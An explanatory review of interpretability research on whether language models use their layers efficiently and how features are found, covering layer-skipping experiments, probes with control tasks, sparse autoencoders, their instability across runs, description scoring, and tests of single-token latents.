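*Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (Csordás, Manning and Potts, 2025) tested whether large language models use extra layers to build on earlier results or only to spread the same computation over more layers. Most of the experiments ran Llama 3.1 70B, an openly available model with 80 layers, on ten random problems from GSM8K, a school mathematics dataset.

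Their main test skips one layer. The researchers run the model normally and record what each layer adds to the residual stream. They then run it again with one layer switched off, so that the stream passes that layer unchanged. For every later layer, they compute

‖normal addition − addition after the skip‖ / ‖normal addition‖

where the bars stand for the length of a vector. A result of 0 means that the later layer didn't depend on the skipped one. A result of 1 means that its output changed by as much as its normal size. The researchers took the largest value over all tokens and prompts, because a layer might matter only on the rare occasions when a problem needs it.

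Skipping a layer in the first half of the model strongly affected later layers, much more than skipping one in the second half did. The late layers were still about as important as the early ones for predicting the next token. They seem to contribute to the prediction separately rather than build on one another.

In a second version, the researchers skipped a layer only at earlier tokens and measured the effect on later ones. Skipping layers in the second half had almost no effect, except for a few near the top. The researchers take this to mean that the late layers don't produce results that the model reuses. The architecture may explain part of the difference, since only the last ten layers can carry a result from layer 70 to later tokens in the same pass.

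Two further measurements show a change at about the same point. Most layers in the first half add vectors that point partly against the existing stream, which suggests that they erase information, while later layers mostly strengthen what is already there. The logit lens applies the model's final unembedding to the stream at an earlier layer, which shows what the model would predict if it stopped there. From around the middle layers, these predictions quickly become more like the final one.

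If models solved hard problems in more steps, they should use later layers for them. Csordás and colleagues tested this with a depth score, the average layer number weighted by each layer's importance:

depth score = Σ *l* *e*ₗ / Σ *e*ₗ

Here *e*ₗ is the effect of skipping layer *l* on later tokens. If only layers 10 and 30 mattered, and they mattered equally, the score would be 20. The researchers used 20 random examples for each difficulty level of the MATH dataset, and 20 for each number of hops in a dataset of multi-hop factual questions. The score didn't rise with difficulty or the number of hops.

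They also tested how far into the model each part of a problem still matters. At a chosen layer, they replaced one token's residual stream with an average vector and measured how much the answer changed. In a basic arithmetic problem, all the tokens mattered until about the middle of the model, whereas a model that calculated step by step should stop using the early numbers before the later ones. The pattern was less clear for a two-hop question.

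In the last experiment, the researchers tried to predict the internal vectors of Qwen 2.5 14B, which has 48 layers, from those of Qwen 2.5 1.5B, which has 28. They trained a separate linear map for every pair of layers. Layers at the same relative depth matched best, so the middle of one model corresponds roughly to the middle of the other. The researchers conclude that the larger model spreads the same kind of computation over more layers.

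This conclusion goes further than the evidence, which comes from a single pair of models. The pattern shows which layers match best, but even the best-matching layers can differ in important ways. The error also measures the whole vector, so a map could predict most of it and still miss a feature that only the larger model computes.

### Model size, reasoning training and difficulty

*What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (Hu, Zhou and Zhang, 2025) extends these tests to more models. It defines effective depth as the layer where a model changes from building up information to refining its prediction. It locates this layer in three ways: where the layers' additions to the residual stream start to strengthen it instead of opposing it, where the difference between the logit lens prediction and the final prediction falls below half its maximum, and where the top five tokens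 of those two predictions first overlap by more than 30%.

For versions of Qwen 2.5 trained to follow instructions, the results on GSM8K were:

| Model size | Layers | Stream direction | Prediction difference | Top-five overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 28 | 20 (75%) | 22 (82%) | 23 (86%) |
| 7B | 28 | 20 (75%) | 25 (93%) | 26 (96%) |
| 14B | 48 | 32 (69%) | 41 (88%) | 45 (96%) |
| 32B | 64 | 46 (73%) | 58 (92%) | 60 (95%) |

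The percentages are Hu and colleagues' ratios of effective to total depth, with layers counted from zero. As models get deeper, the ratio stays roughly constant when measured by stream direction and rises slightly by the other two measures. Deeper models therefore have more effective layers, but also more layers that only refine the prediction.

Training a model to write long chains of reasoning didn't increase its effective depth. Measured by stream direction, the change came at layer 42 in a 32B model trained on reasoning from DeepSeek-R1, and at layer 46 in the base model. Reasoning models seem to gain from writing more tokens rather than from deeper computation within each pass.

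Harder tasks made little difference to effective depth either. Measured by stream direction, the 32B base model's effective depth was 43 on HellaSwag, a test of everyday language understanding, and 46 on AIME 2024, a set of competition mathematics problems. Measured by top-five overlap, it was 61 on HellaSwag and 60 on AIME 2024.

Hu and colleagues acknowledge that their measures are somewhat unstable. A 1.5B reasoning model had an effective depth of 1 on GSM8K by prediction difference, but 23 by top-five overlap. The choice of measure also matters for the larger claim that models underuse their depth, because in the 14B model in the table, the change comes after about two thirds of the layers by one measure and almost at the end by another.

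### Whether late refinement means that features are shallow

Effective depth marks where the whole model changes its behaviour, not how many steps are behind any particular feature, so these experiments don't show that the features in language models come from shallow circuits. Even if the second half of an 80-layer model only refined predictions, the first half would have room for a circuit of 40 steps, and eight-hop induction takes only five steps.

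The samples are also small. If a model used a 30-step circuit on one problem in a thousand, ten random problems would have only about a 1% chance of including one that used it. Taking the largest effect helps researchers notice rare events within their sample, but it can't reveal computations that no problem in the sample requires.

A similar problem arises within each vector, because a layer adds many features at once. If one feature makes up 1% of the squared length of a layer's output and is at right angles to the rest, removing it changes the output by only 0.1 on the scale of the skipping test. So a feature could depend completely on an earlier layer while the average dependence between the two layers looks weak.

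Redundancy can also hide a dependence. Suppose two layers compute the same intermediate result and a later layer needs it. Skipping either one has little effect because the other still supplies the result, so the test would miss a step the circuit needs. Skipping a layer can also suggest a dependence that doesn't exist, because later layers then receive inputs unlike any in training, and their output may change even if they don't use the skipped layer's result.

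Csordás and colleagues cite work by Gromov and others, who removed half of a model's layers with little effect on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. Redundancy is a less likely explanation when so many layers are removed together, so the result supports the view that many questions need relatively few layers. Removing the layers did harm performance in mathematics, where people would most expect a model to build on intermediate results.

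The flat depth score is stronger evidence against long chains than against short ones, which it may miss. With the doubling method, four hops take only one more layer than two, and a shift of one layer would be hard to see in an average over 20 examples and 80 layers. This objection is weaker for factual questions than for *k*-hop induction, because doubling works when every link is in the text and every position can do its own lookup, and a factual question often leaves out the links.

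Some of the data from Csordás and colleagues directly suggest circuits with several steps. In one experiment, they subtracted a layer's contribution from the input of each later layer separately, without letting the changes spread. Most pairs of layers hardly interacted, but a few interacted strongly, sometimes when the layers were far apart. The researchers compare these pairs to induction heads. You would expect this pattern if a model contained specific circuits that an average over all layers obscures.

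### Evidence that depth matters

Deeper models generally perform better. Across 132 openly available base models, Csordás and colleagues found that the number of layers predicted benchmark scores even after they controlled for the width of the residual stream and of the MLPs. This is a correlation, and deeper models may differ in other ways, such as the amount or quality of their training data.

An earlier experiment gives better evidence because it kept both the number of parameters and the training data the same while varying depth. In *The Impact of Depth on Compositional Generalization in Transformer Language Models* (2023), Petty, van Steenkiste and colleagues trained three groups of models, with about 41, 134 and 374 million parameters. Within each group, they made the MLPs narrower as they added layers, so that the number of parameters stayed about the same. The models with the lowest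 perplexity, a standard measure of how poorly a model predicts text, had 5, 12 and 24 layers respectively. In the largest group, the one-layer model had almost twice the perplexity of the best one.

Petty and colleagues then tested whether the models could combine familiar parts in new ways. One task used "hedgehog" as the object of a sentence when the training examples had it only as the subject. Deeper models did better than shallower ones, even when the researchers compared them at a point in training where they predicted text no better. These results show that depth helps with such generalisation up to a point, although Csordás and colleagues cite the work as evidence that it doesn't.

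On three of the four tasks, performance levelled off after two to six layers, depending on the task. Two of these tasks tested new uses of words separately from new sentence structures, such as more deeply nested clauses. Extra depth helped mainly with the new uses, and even the deepest models failed on the new structures. The experiment is therefore good evidence against one-layer explanations of what these models can do, but little evidence that they rely on very long computations.

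The largest Qwen 3 model that Csordás and colleagues examined, with 32 billion parameters, also departs from the usual pattern. Its early layers seem to collect information without building much on one another's results from earlier tokens. Around layer 40, the model starts to combine this information across the text, and one layer uses the results of many earlier ones. The claim that models stop building on earlier results halfway through therefore doesn't hold for all models, though a study of Llama alone would have missed this.

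Training seems to affect how models use their layers. Csordás and colleagues trained smaller models from scratch on arithmetic and found that later steps of a calculation used later layers. The effect was stronger in a model that reuses the same layers several times, and stronger still when that model was trained to predict only the answers. On longer multiplication and division problems, predicting only the answers raised the layer-reusing model's accuracy from 36% to 63%, and a standard transformer's from 41% to 48%. Fine-tuning an existing Llama model on similar problems had little effect on how deep its calculations went.

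## How features are found, and what each method favours

To learn how many steps produce a single feature, a researcher first has to find that feature, because averages over whole layers can't show this. Every method finds some kinds of feature more readily than others.

### Probes and control tasks

A probe starts from a property that the researcher chose in advance. The researcher runs the model on labelled examples, records the activation vector *h* at some layer, and trains a classifier to predict the label from *h*. For a yes-or-no property, a linear probe computes

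score = *w* · *h* + *b*

and answers yes when the score is above zero. Training changes only the weights *w* and the constant *b*, and the language model stays as it was.

A probe may achieve high accuracy because the vector contains the property in a form that is easy to read, or because the probe computes the property from something else in the vector. For example, if the current word can still be identified from the vector, a large enough probe can memorise which words are nouns, even if the model has no representation of nouns.

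*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) proposes measuring a probe's selectivity, which is its accuracy on a real task minus its accuracy on a control task. The paper's main example of a real task is labelling each word with its part of speech. The control task gives every word in the vocabulary a fixed random label, so "dog" might count as an adverb wherever it occurs. A language model has no reason to represent these labels, so a probe can get them right only by recognising each word and memorising its label.

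They tested probes on the first layer of ELMo, a language model from before transformers became standard:

| Probe | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| MLP with 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| MLP with 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three probes score about equally well on the real labels. But the large MLP also learned most of the random labels, so its 97.3% is weak evidence about what ELMo represents.

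Comparing layers by probe accuracy alone can favour surface information. In ELMo, the linear probe was slightly more accurate on the first layer than on the second (97.2% against 96.6%), but its selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the probe may be more accurate on the first layer because word identity is easier to access there.

Later work criticised control tasks. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that they remove the ambiguity of real language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, but in a control task it always has the same label, so the ideal probe only has to memorise each word's label. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that control accuracy measures only the probe, because that accuracy dropped substantially when the vectors came from a model with random weights. *Information-Theoretic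 Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) instead measures how compactly the labels can be encoded given the vectors, and reports that this removes the need to tune a probe for selectivity.

Control tasks are still in use. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability for AI safety, presents them as a baseline and takes high selectivity as a sign that the vectors encode the property. Even if they do, the property may be a surface feature. A table of each word's most common part of speech would label most words in English text correctly, and a selective probe could be reading such a table from the model. The probe also can't show whether later layers use the property.

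### How a sparse autoencoder splits a vector

A sparse autoencoder needs no labels to learn its dictionary of directions. In the version that Anthropic described in April 2024, the encoder turns an activation vector *x* into a list of strengths *f*, one per latent, and the decoder turns the strengths back into an approximation *x̂*:

*f* = ReLU(*W*ₑ *x* + *b*ₑ)

*x̂* = *W*𝒹 *f* + *b*𝒹

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each column of *W*𝒹 is the direction *d* of one latent. Training minimises the average over many vectors of

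loss = ‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + λ Σ *f*ᵢ ‖*d*ᵢ‖

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second, the L1 penalty, increases with the number of latents used and their strengths, and λ sets its weight. The penalty includes the length of each direction because training could otherwise lower it by shrinking the strengths and lengthening the directions to compensate.

In a small example, the activation vectors have two entries and the dictionary has three latents. The first entry is high on French text and the second on legal text. The decoder's constant is zero and λ is 1.

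| Latent | Encoder weights | Encoder constant | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| French | (1, −1) | 0 | (1, 0) |
| Legal | (−2, 1) | 0 | (0, 1) |
| French legal | (0.6, 0.8) | −0.5 | (0.6, 0.8) |

The vector *x* = (3, 4) comes from a French contract. The encoder computes 3 − 4 = −1 for the first latent, −6 + 4 = −2 for the second, and 1.8 + 3.2 − 0.5 = 4.5 for the third. ReLU sets the two negative values to zero, so only the "French legal" latent is active. The decoder returns 4.5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (2.7, 3.6). The squared error is 0.3² + 0.4² = 0.25 and the penalty is 4.5, so the loss is 4.75.

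The other two latents would reconstruct the vector perfectly at strengths 3 and 4, but the penalty would be 7. Their lowest possible loss is 6.5, at strengths 2.5 and 3.5, so the combined latent has the lower loss. Its strength is 4.5 rather than the 5 that would reproduce the vector exactly, because at λ = 1 the last half unit would add more to the penalty than it would take off the error.

*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) avoids this shrinkage with an activation function called TopK, which keeps the *k* largest values and sets the rest to zero. This replaces the penalty, so the loss is just the reconstruction error. In the example, with no encoder constants, the three values are −1, −2 and 5. With *k* = 1, TopK keeps only the 5, and the decoder returns (3, 4) exactly. Another variant, JumpReLU, learns a separate threshold for each latent and sets values below it to zero.

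### What the training objective favours

This calculation does not depend on how the model arrived at (3, 4). The model may have recognised French and legal text separately and added the two results without computing the combination, or it may have a layer that detects French contracts. The autoencoder learns the same latent in both cases. Anthropic points out that ordinary dictionary learning uses only the model's activations, not its weights.

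The loss does depend on how often a pattern occurs and how strong it is. Leaving the penalty aside, a latent that captures a pattern of strength *s* on a fraction *p* of tokens lowers the average squared error by about

*p* × *s*²

Leaving out a pattern of strength 5 adds 0.25 to the mean squared error if the pattern occurs on 1% of tokens, but only 0.000025 if it occurs on one token in a million. A dictionary with a limited number of entries will therefore tend to cover common words, punctuation and formatting before an intermediate result that the model needs only on a few unusual questions. Common patterns can also be abstract, such as the language or topic of a text, so this bias doesn't by itself make latents shallow.

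Bricken and colleagues chose a sparse autoencoder partly because it is weak. A more powerful method, like a large probe, might recover information that the model itself can't access. They also acknowledged that latents could in theory reflect only the training text. Comparisons with untrained networks partly test this possibility.

Anthropic suggested including latents' effects in the training objective, by adding terms to the loss so that only a few latents account for the model's output on any given input. In a brief trial on a one-layer model, the resulting latents seemed about as good as ordinary ones. Even if the method worked better, it would add information about what a latent affects, but not about the steps that produced it.

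### Different runs, different dictionaries

An autoencoder starts training from random weights, and different starting weights lead to different dictionaries. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two autoencoders that differed only in random seed, each with about 32,000 latents, on the same layer of Pythia 160M, a small open model. They paired latents across the dictionaries and counted a pair as shared if the two encoder directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 and so did the two decoder directions, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle.

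By this measure, the two dictionaries shared only 42% of their latents. Dictionaries of 131,000 latents trained on Llama 3 8B shared 30%. With nine dictionaries for Pythia, about 35% of latents still appeared in only one. Paulo and Belrose attribute this to the loss having many local optima, which are solutions that no small change can improve.

Critics of Paulo and Belrose can cite *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024), which reports that its training runs were robust to the random seed, though it compared only two. Earlier studies also reported more than 90% overlap in GPT-2. Paulo and Belrose say these studies used smaller dictionaries with ReLU, and that their own ReLU dictionaries also overlapped more than their TopK ones.

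Larger dictionaries shared fewer latents with each other than smaller ones did. This counts against the strong feature hypothesis, under which wide dictionaries should agree. The evidence isn't conclusive, because longer training increased the overlap and the larger dictionaries may have needed more training.

In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK autoencoders on layer 7 of GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents, and checked how often each latent in one dictionary had a close match in the other 95. On average, a latent had a match in about 75% of them. Many latents recurred almost every time, and a smaller group almost never did. The average is higher than Paulo and Belrose's figure, but the two are hard to compare because the model and dictionary size differ and a match here required only similar decoder directions.

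The latents that rarely recurred (unstable latents) were mostly surface detectors. Their automatic descriptions contained the word "substring" in 38.9% of cases, against 11.3% for stable latents, and the word "phrase" in 4.1%, against 32.0%. Unstable latents were also active less often, on 0.18% of tokens on average, against 0.44%. To compensate, Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many unstable latents as stable ones, but this still did much less damage to the reconstruction and to the model's predictions than removing the stable ones.

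Stable latents were more often described in terms of phrases, grammatical roles and broader meanings. This is some evidence against the view that dictionaries succeed because they contain detectors for word fragments. However, some stable latents still respond to single words, and a latent for a grammatical role may take only a step or two to compute.

Unstable latents change direction from run to run, but together they cover much the same region of the vector space each time, so they aren't pure noise. Many different pairs of axes can describe the same flat surface, and each run seems to produce a different set of axes for the region. It may therefore make little sense to ask how many steps it took to compute one of these latents, because the next run would divide the region differently.

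### Features too rare to find

Paulo and Belrose found that the rarest latents were the least likely to appear in other dictionaries. Some features may be so rare that no dictionary contains them. In Anthropic's July 2024 notes, Olah calls these the "dark matter" of neural networks. One of his examples is the San Francisco coffee shops that seemed to have no latents of their own.

Olah compares dictionary learning to a telescope that first shows the brightest stars and then, as it improves, fainter ones. Researchers may be unable to find features below some frequency without methods that are orders of magnitude more efficient. This is plausible, since a feature active on one token in a billion would have appeared only about eight times in the 8 billion activation vectors that Bricken and colleagues used to train their autoencoders.

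The features missing from a catalogue, known as dark matter, could cause it to overstate or understate the share of features that come from shallow circuits. Olah suggests that many missing features may be for memorised passages, which a model might handle with a lookup. But an intermediate result in an unusual chain of reasoning could be just as rare, so its absence from a dictionary is poor evidence that the model doesn't compute it.

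### Names and scores

After training, a latent has only a number. To name it, researchers usually collect the passages on which it is most active and ask a language model to describe what they have in common. They then commonly compute the description's auto-interpretability score in one of three ways:

- In simulation, a language model reads the description and predicts the latent's strength on every token. The score is based on the correlation between predicted and actual strengths.
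- In detection, the model sees whole passages and decides which of them activate the latent. Paulo and Belrose used 100 active and 100 inactive passages for each latent.
- In fuzzing, some tokens in each passage are highlighted, and the model decides whether they are the ones on which the latent is active.

All three can give a simple description a better score than a correct one. Suppose a latent tracks speakers who say something they don't believe, and 90 of its 100 active passages contain a word like "lie" or "betray", but only 2 of the 100 inactive ones do. The description "words about lying" correctly classifies 90 active and 98 inactive passages, for a detection score of 0.94. The correct description requires the judge to work out what each speaker believes. If the judge correctly classifies 85 active and 95 inactive passages, that description scores only 0.90. Inactive passages that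 mention lying would expose the mistake, but a random sample contains few of them.

Simulation has a similar bias, because activation strengths are easier to predict token by token when the description names particular tokens. Fuzzing works well for a latent that is active on the word "betray", but less well for one that depends on a contradiction between two distant sentences, where the highlighted tokens may look arbitrary.

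High scores also don't show that a latent is reproducible. Paulo and Belrose examined a latent that responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Its description had a detection score of 0.87, but the latent's closest match in the second dictionary was almost unrelated.

The most active passages also show only one end of a latent's range. Bricken and colleagues studied a latent for Arabic script in a one-layer model. Arabic made up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the latent was active. That share was 98% at activations above 5 but only 25% at the weakest activations. A description based on the strongest examples would miss the other text that activates the latent weakly.

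In a sample of random text, the same latent failed to activate on five occurrences of the prefix "al-", the Arabic word for "the". Another latent specific to Arabic script was active in exactly those places.

Anthropic found much larger gaps in Claude 3 Sonnet. A later Claude model rated 160,000 short passages for their relevance to each of several concepts, and the researchers checked whether the latent named after each concept was active anywhere in the most relevant passages. The latents for brain science, transit infrastructure and tourist attractions were inactive in most of them. For example, the brain science latent was inactive on a passage about how nerve fibres regrow in the central nervous system. Other latents, including one that seemed to favour text very close to the word "brain", covered part of the gap. A label like "brain science" may therefore describe a group of narrower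 latents, some of them near-surface detectors, better than any one of them.

### What ablation and steering show

Descriptions and scores concern the texts that activate a latent. To test whether the model uses the latent, researchers change its value and run the remaining layers. In ablation they set it to zero, and in steering they set it to a value they choose, often a high one. In a well-known demonstration of steering, researchers amplified a latent for the Golden Gate Bridge in a Claude model, and the model kept bringing up the bridge in its answers.

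When Bricken and colleagues ablated the Arabic latent, the model became worse at predicting Arabic script but better at predicting a full stop in the same text. They then gave the model the numbers from 1 to 10 and held the latent at its maximum, and the continuation changed as expected if the latent represents Arabic.

Any large enough change to a vector will affect the output, so tests that change one need controls. Anthropic set latents to zero or doubled them in a four-layer model, then compared the damage to predictions with the damage from other changes of the same size. Changes to latents had more effect, which suggests that the dictionary had found directions that matter for the model's predictions. Anthropic describes the results as preliminary.

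Steering can't reveal how the model computed a latent, and the reason is simple. It replaces *x* with

*x*′ = *x* + *a* *d*

where *a* is the size of the change and *d* is the latent's direction. The layers after this point receive *x*′ and nothing else about the latent's history. Whether the latent came from a lookup in layer 1 or a chain of twenty steps, the same *x*′ at every position leads to the same output. The Golden Gate demonstration would have looked the same if the latent had been a detector for the bridge's name. To learn what produces a latent, a researcher has to change its inputs or the earlier layers and see how the latent responds.

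### Reading a latent from the weights

Liu and Deng's weight-based account of January 2026 treats a latent as two vectors with different jobs. The encoder vector reads from the residual stream and determines when the latent is active. The decoder vector is what the latent writes when it is. Four products with the model's own weights then give a picture of the latent without any text:

- encoder vector × embedding: the input tokens that tend to activate it
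- decoder vector × unembedding: the output tokens it makes more likely
- decoder vector × query weights of the next layer: what its position looks for
- decoder vector × key weights of the next layer: how much attention its position attracts

Under one test, a latent is "semantic" if its top tokens are similar in spelling, close together in the embedding space, and clearly ahead of the rest. The name is somewhat misleading, because the test measures a tie to a family of tokens, which is closer to what a surface feature would show than to meaning in the usual sense. One latent in Gemma 2 9B passes with the tokens "freezer", "refrigeration" and "ice", but another passes with "Ex", "ex" and "EX".

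About 24% of latents in Gemma 2 2B and 26% in Gemma 2 9B pass when judged by output tokens. The share is high in the early layers, falls in the middle and rises again towards the end. The totals depend heavily on the cutoffs, ranging from 10% to 51% for the 9B model across the settings tested, but the pattern across layers is much more stable.

Llama 3.1 8B uses different matrices for embedding and unembedding, while Gemma uses one for both, so in Llama a latent's ties to input tokens can be separated from its ties to output tokens. Many latents in Llama's first layers have clear ties to input tokens, but hardly any do after the first third of the model. Almost no latents are tied to output tokens at the start, but more than half are in the last layer.

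Many latents also affect where the model attends. Liu and Deng simulated attention between latents and looked for those that would give more than 95% of their attention to ten others in at least one head. About 54% of latents in Gemma 2 9B met this criterion, compared with 10% in Llama. Latents with clear ties to tokens generally played a smaller part in attention than the rest in Gemma, but could play a larger part in Llama's early layers.

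Ablation supported the predictions. Removing a "semantic" latent changed the score of its top token by a median of 0.8 to 7.1, depending on the layer, while removing a comparable latent that was not semantic changed it by at most about 0.13. Removing a latent the method had selected for its focused attention typically shifted the attention pattern at least 43 times as much as removing a comparison latent. These results are strong evidence about what latents do, and they also show why a description of the input can be incomplete, since a latent may matter mainly for directing attention.

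The account explains less about how the model computes a latent. Liu and Deng acknowledge that ablation removes a latent's output and so can't test what activates it. The product with the embedding covers only the direct path from the current token. If a latent has no clear tie to input tokens, it may depend on a single attention head in layer 1 or on a long chain of components, and the product would look much the same in either case.

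To tell these cases apart, a researcher has to follow the latent's inputs back through the layers, for instance with transcoders. The methods so far can answer these questions:

| Method | Is the property present? | Does the model use it? | How did the model compute it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe with a control task | Yes, if the researcher chose the property in advance | No | No |
| Sparse autoencoder | It suggests candidates, mainly common ones | No | No |
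| Description and score | It tests how well a label fits, often on strong or random examples | No | No |
| Ablation and steering | No, the label has to come from elsewhere | Yes, on the inputs tested | No |
| Weight-based reading | It shows ties to tokens | It predicts direct effects, which ablation can test | Only for a direct path from the current token |

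## Features that a lookup on tokens explains, and those it does not

Tracing a latent's inputs back through the layers takes a lot of work, which is unnecessary if the current token alone is enough to reproduce the latent's activity. Researchers therefore often begin by measuring how closely a latent depends on particular tokens.

### Token entropy and concentration

To compute a latent's token entropy, you add up its activation on each token over a set of texts and divide by the total. The result, *p*ₜ, is the share of the activation that falls on token *t*. The entropy is

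*H* = −Σ *p*ₜ log₂ *p*ₜ

A latent that is active on only one token has an entropy of 0 bits. If 90% of the activation falls on "lie" and 10% on "lies", the entropy is 0.14 + 0.33 = 0.47 bits. If the activation is spread evenly over 64 tokens, the entropy is log₂ 64 = 6 bits.

A related measure is the share held by a latent's top 30 tokens. This is 100% for the "lie" latent and 47% (30/64) for the latent with 64 tokens. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, the share was above 50% for 30% to 78% of the latents, depending on the configuration.

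*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* computed the entropy from the passages on which each latent was most active. In trained Pythia models, entropy rose from layer to layer, so later latents depended less on single tokens. It tended to be lower in versions with random weights. Gerasimov and colleagues counted how often a latent was active on each token, regardless of how strongly. Among stable latents, those with low entropy responded to single words and close synonyms, and those with high entropy to concepts with many wordings. Among unstable latents, those with low entropy responded to punctuation, and those with high entropy to fragments of words. High entropy can therefore indicate either a broad concept or a mixture of fragments.

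The measure can also mislead in both directions about whether a lookup is enough. If the 64 tokens are all colour words, the latent has high entropy, but a table with 64 entries reproduces it. A latent that is active on "the" only in mathematical text has an entropy of 0 bits, yet the current token doesn't determine whether it is active.

A more direct test is to predict a latent's activity on each token from a table of its average activity on that token. If a colour latent has the same strength on every colour word, the table predicts its activity exactly. For the latent that is active on "the" in mathematical text, suppose that one token in twenty is "the", that one "the" in twenty is in mathematical text, and that the latent always has the same strength when active. The table then explains only about 5% of the variance in its activity.

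### What one layer can produce

Latents that depend on context in this way don't need a deep model. In 2023, Bricken and colleagues found them in a transformer with one attention layer and one MLP. Besides the latent for Arabic script, its dictionary had latents for Hebrew script, DNA sequences, and base64, a way of writing computer data as letters and digits. It also had hundreds of latents for "the" in different kinds of text, including separate ones for physics and mathematics, which the researchers had not expected.

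A one-layer model may have so many latents for "the" because different words follow it in different fields. In materials science, for example, the next word is often "magnetic", "coupling" or "electron". Only the unembedding comes after the MLP in a one-layer model, so the MLP's latents act directly on the scores of the next token. A separate latent for each field lets the model raise the scores of different words. Attention can supply the field by mixing in information from earlier words, and the MLP can combine that information with the current token.

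A latent for "the" in mathematical text at layer 40 of a large model may therefore take no more steps to compute than the one-layer model's version. It could also be more accurate, or respond to subtler signs of mathematics, and a reader couldn't tell from its label.

### Moving the lookup out of the dictionary

Many latents in deeper models are simpler than these. In *Tokenized SAEs*, Dooms and Wilhelm (2025) examined a public set of autoencoders for GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers. They estimate that 35% to 45% of the latents mainly reconstruct common single tokens, and that almost 70% reconstruct common token pairs.

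Dooms and Wilhelm give two reasons. The first is that some short sequences of tokens are more than a million times as common as others, and the training objective favours common patterns. The second is that the last few tokens determine much of the vector. When the two researchers gave GPT-2 small only the last three tokens of a text, its vectors generally pointed in much the same direction as with the whole text.

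When the model was run on each token by itself, 76% of latents at layer 8 were active on at least one token. This figure probably overstates the share of surface features, because a latent for banks as businesses could be active on "bank" by itself but not on "river bank". A minority of latents were not active on any of the 212,000 most common sequences of up to six tokens, and these latents seemed to have more interesting meanings.

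Dooms and Wilhelm's solution is to give the autoencoder its own lookup table. The decoder becomes

*x̂* = *W*𝒹 *f* + *b*𝒹 + *L*(*t*)

where *L*(*t*) is a vector for the current token *t*. It starts as the vector that the model produces for that token without context, and training then adjusts it. The dictionary has to explain only what the table leaves out.

Autoencoders with the table reached the same reconstruction quality with about 25% fewer active latents. Fewer than 5% of their latents responded strongly to any lone token. The table also helped in a larger model, Pythia 1.4B. The figures below show how much the model's prediction loss increased when the reconstruction replaced the original vector:

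| Layer of Pythia 1.4B | Ordinary autoencoder | With lookup table | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 7.6% | 4.5% | 41% |
| 16 | 8.1% | 5.5% | 32% |
| 20 | 15.5% | 12.1% | 22% |

The benefit shrinks in later layers, as you would expect if context matters more there. However, these autoencoders were trained on only 70 million tokens, and Dooms and Wilhelm consider them undertrained.

In a sample of about 25 of the remaining latents, most still responded to short patterns, such as parts of words, pairs of tokens, or "in the" followed by any token. One followed a broad theme, film storylines, and another was active when the current token had appeared earlier in the text. Removing the single-token lookup therefore exposed latents that depend on context, but few that clearly need many steps to compute.

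*Beyond Token Scale* reports that in a more recent model, Qwen3.5-9B-Base, only 17.2% of the latents in an ordinary dictionary at layer 21 passed its test for meaning beyond surface rules. The rest aren't all token detectors, since a latent with no clear concept also fails. In a dictionary trained on averages over 32 to 512 tokens, the share that passed rose to 34.8%. The language model was the same, so the share of surface latents depends partly on how researchers train the dictionary.

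Another of their dictionaries learned to predict the average vector of a neighbouring passage. When matching passages from the same document that shared few words, it ranked the correct passage in its top five 77.0% of the time, compared with 64.1% for the best dictionary trained on single tokens. In one example, it matched two passages about volcanic activity that shared no content words. This rules out simple word matching, but not a lookup table in which "lava" and "eruption" have similar vectors.

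### Whether the model uses single-token latents

A latent for a single word could be an artefact of the training data or a signal that the model uses. In *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested this in six models with dictionaries from three families, each trained differently.

The first, strict definition required the second-strongest activation to be at least 30% below the strongest, one word to fill at least 60% of the top 20 places, and the token to be a complete word. Only 364 of about 295,000 latents in GPT-2 small qualified, and 91% of these were in the first layer. Without the whole-word rule, the number rises to 4,227. Both counts are far below Dooms and Wilhelm's estimate, which also includes latents that respond to several tokens.

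For the causal test, Cho and colleagues instead chose latents whose decoder direction closely matched one token's embedding. They set each latent to zero where it was active and measured the change in that token's score. In 178 of 208 layers, the score fell significantly more than when they removed random latents of similar strength.

The effect of removing a latent depended on its layer. With one family of dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B, removing a latent lowered the token's score by an average of 0.02 in the first quarter of the layers and 0.26 in the last quarter. Removing early latents disturbed the following layers more than removing late ones did. Early single-token latents therefore seem to feed later computation, while late ones act more directly on the output.

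The test itself may produce part of the late effect. Gemma uses the same matrix for embedding and unembedding, so removing a direction close to a token's embedding tends to lower that token's score. Cho and colleagues compared the latents with others that had similar alignment to an embedding, and still found an effect in eight of nine settings. They also found it in 31 of 32 layers of Llama 3.1 8B, which has separate matrices. But the test measures the score of the latent's own token at positions where the model has usually just read that token and must predict a different one. The results are good evidence that removing the latent changes the output, but weaker evidence that the model needs the latent to predict well.

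The dictionaries also differed in how redundant their latents appeared. After Cho and colleagues removed a latent, the token's rank at the same layer stayed within twice its earlier value for 96% to 98% of LlamaScope latents, which suggests that other latents carried the same information. The figure was 62% to 71% for GemmaScope latents in Gemma 2 models. The two dictionary families cover different models, so the gap may not come from the dictionaries alone.

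In Gemma models, the effect of removing latents depended on the dictionary they came from. For the same tokens, removing latents from a BatchTopK dictionary did more damage than removing those from GemmaScope, which uses JumpReLU. But when only the activation function differed, the JumpReLU latents mattered more than the TopK ones, so Cho and colleagues suspect that other parts of the training recipe explain the first result. A claim that a model depends on a particular latent should therefore name the dictionary it came from.

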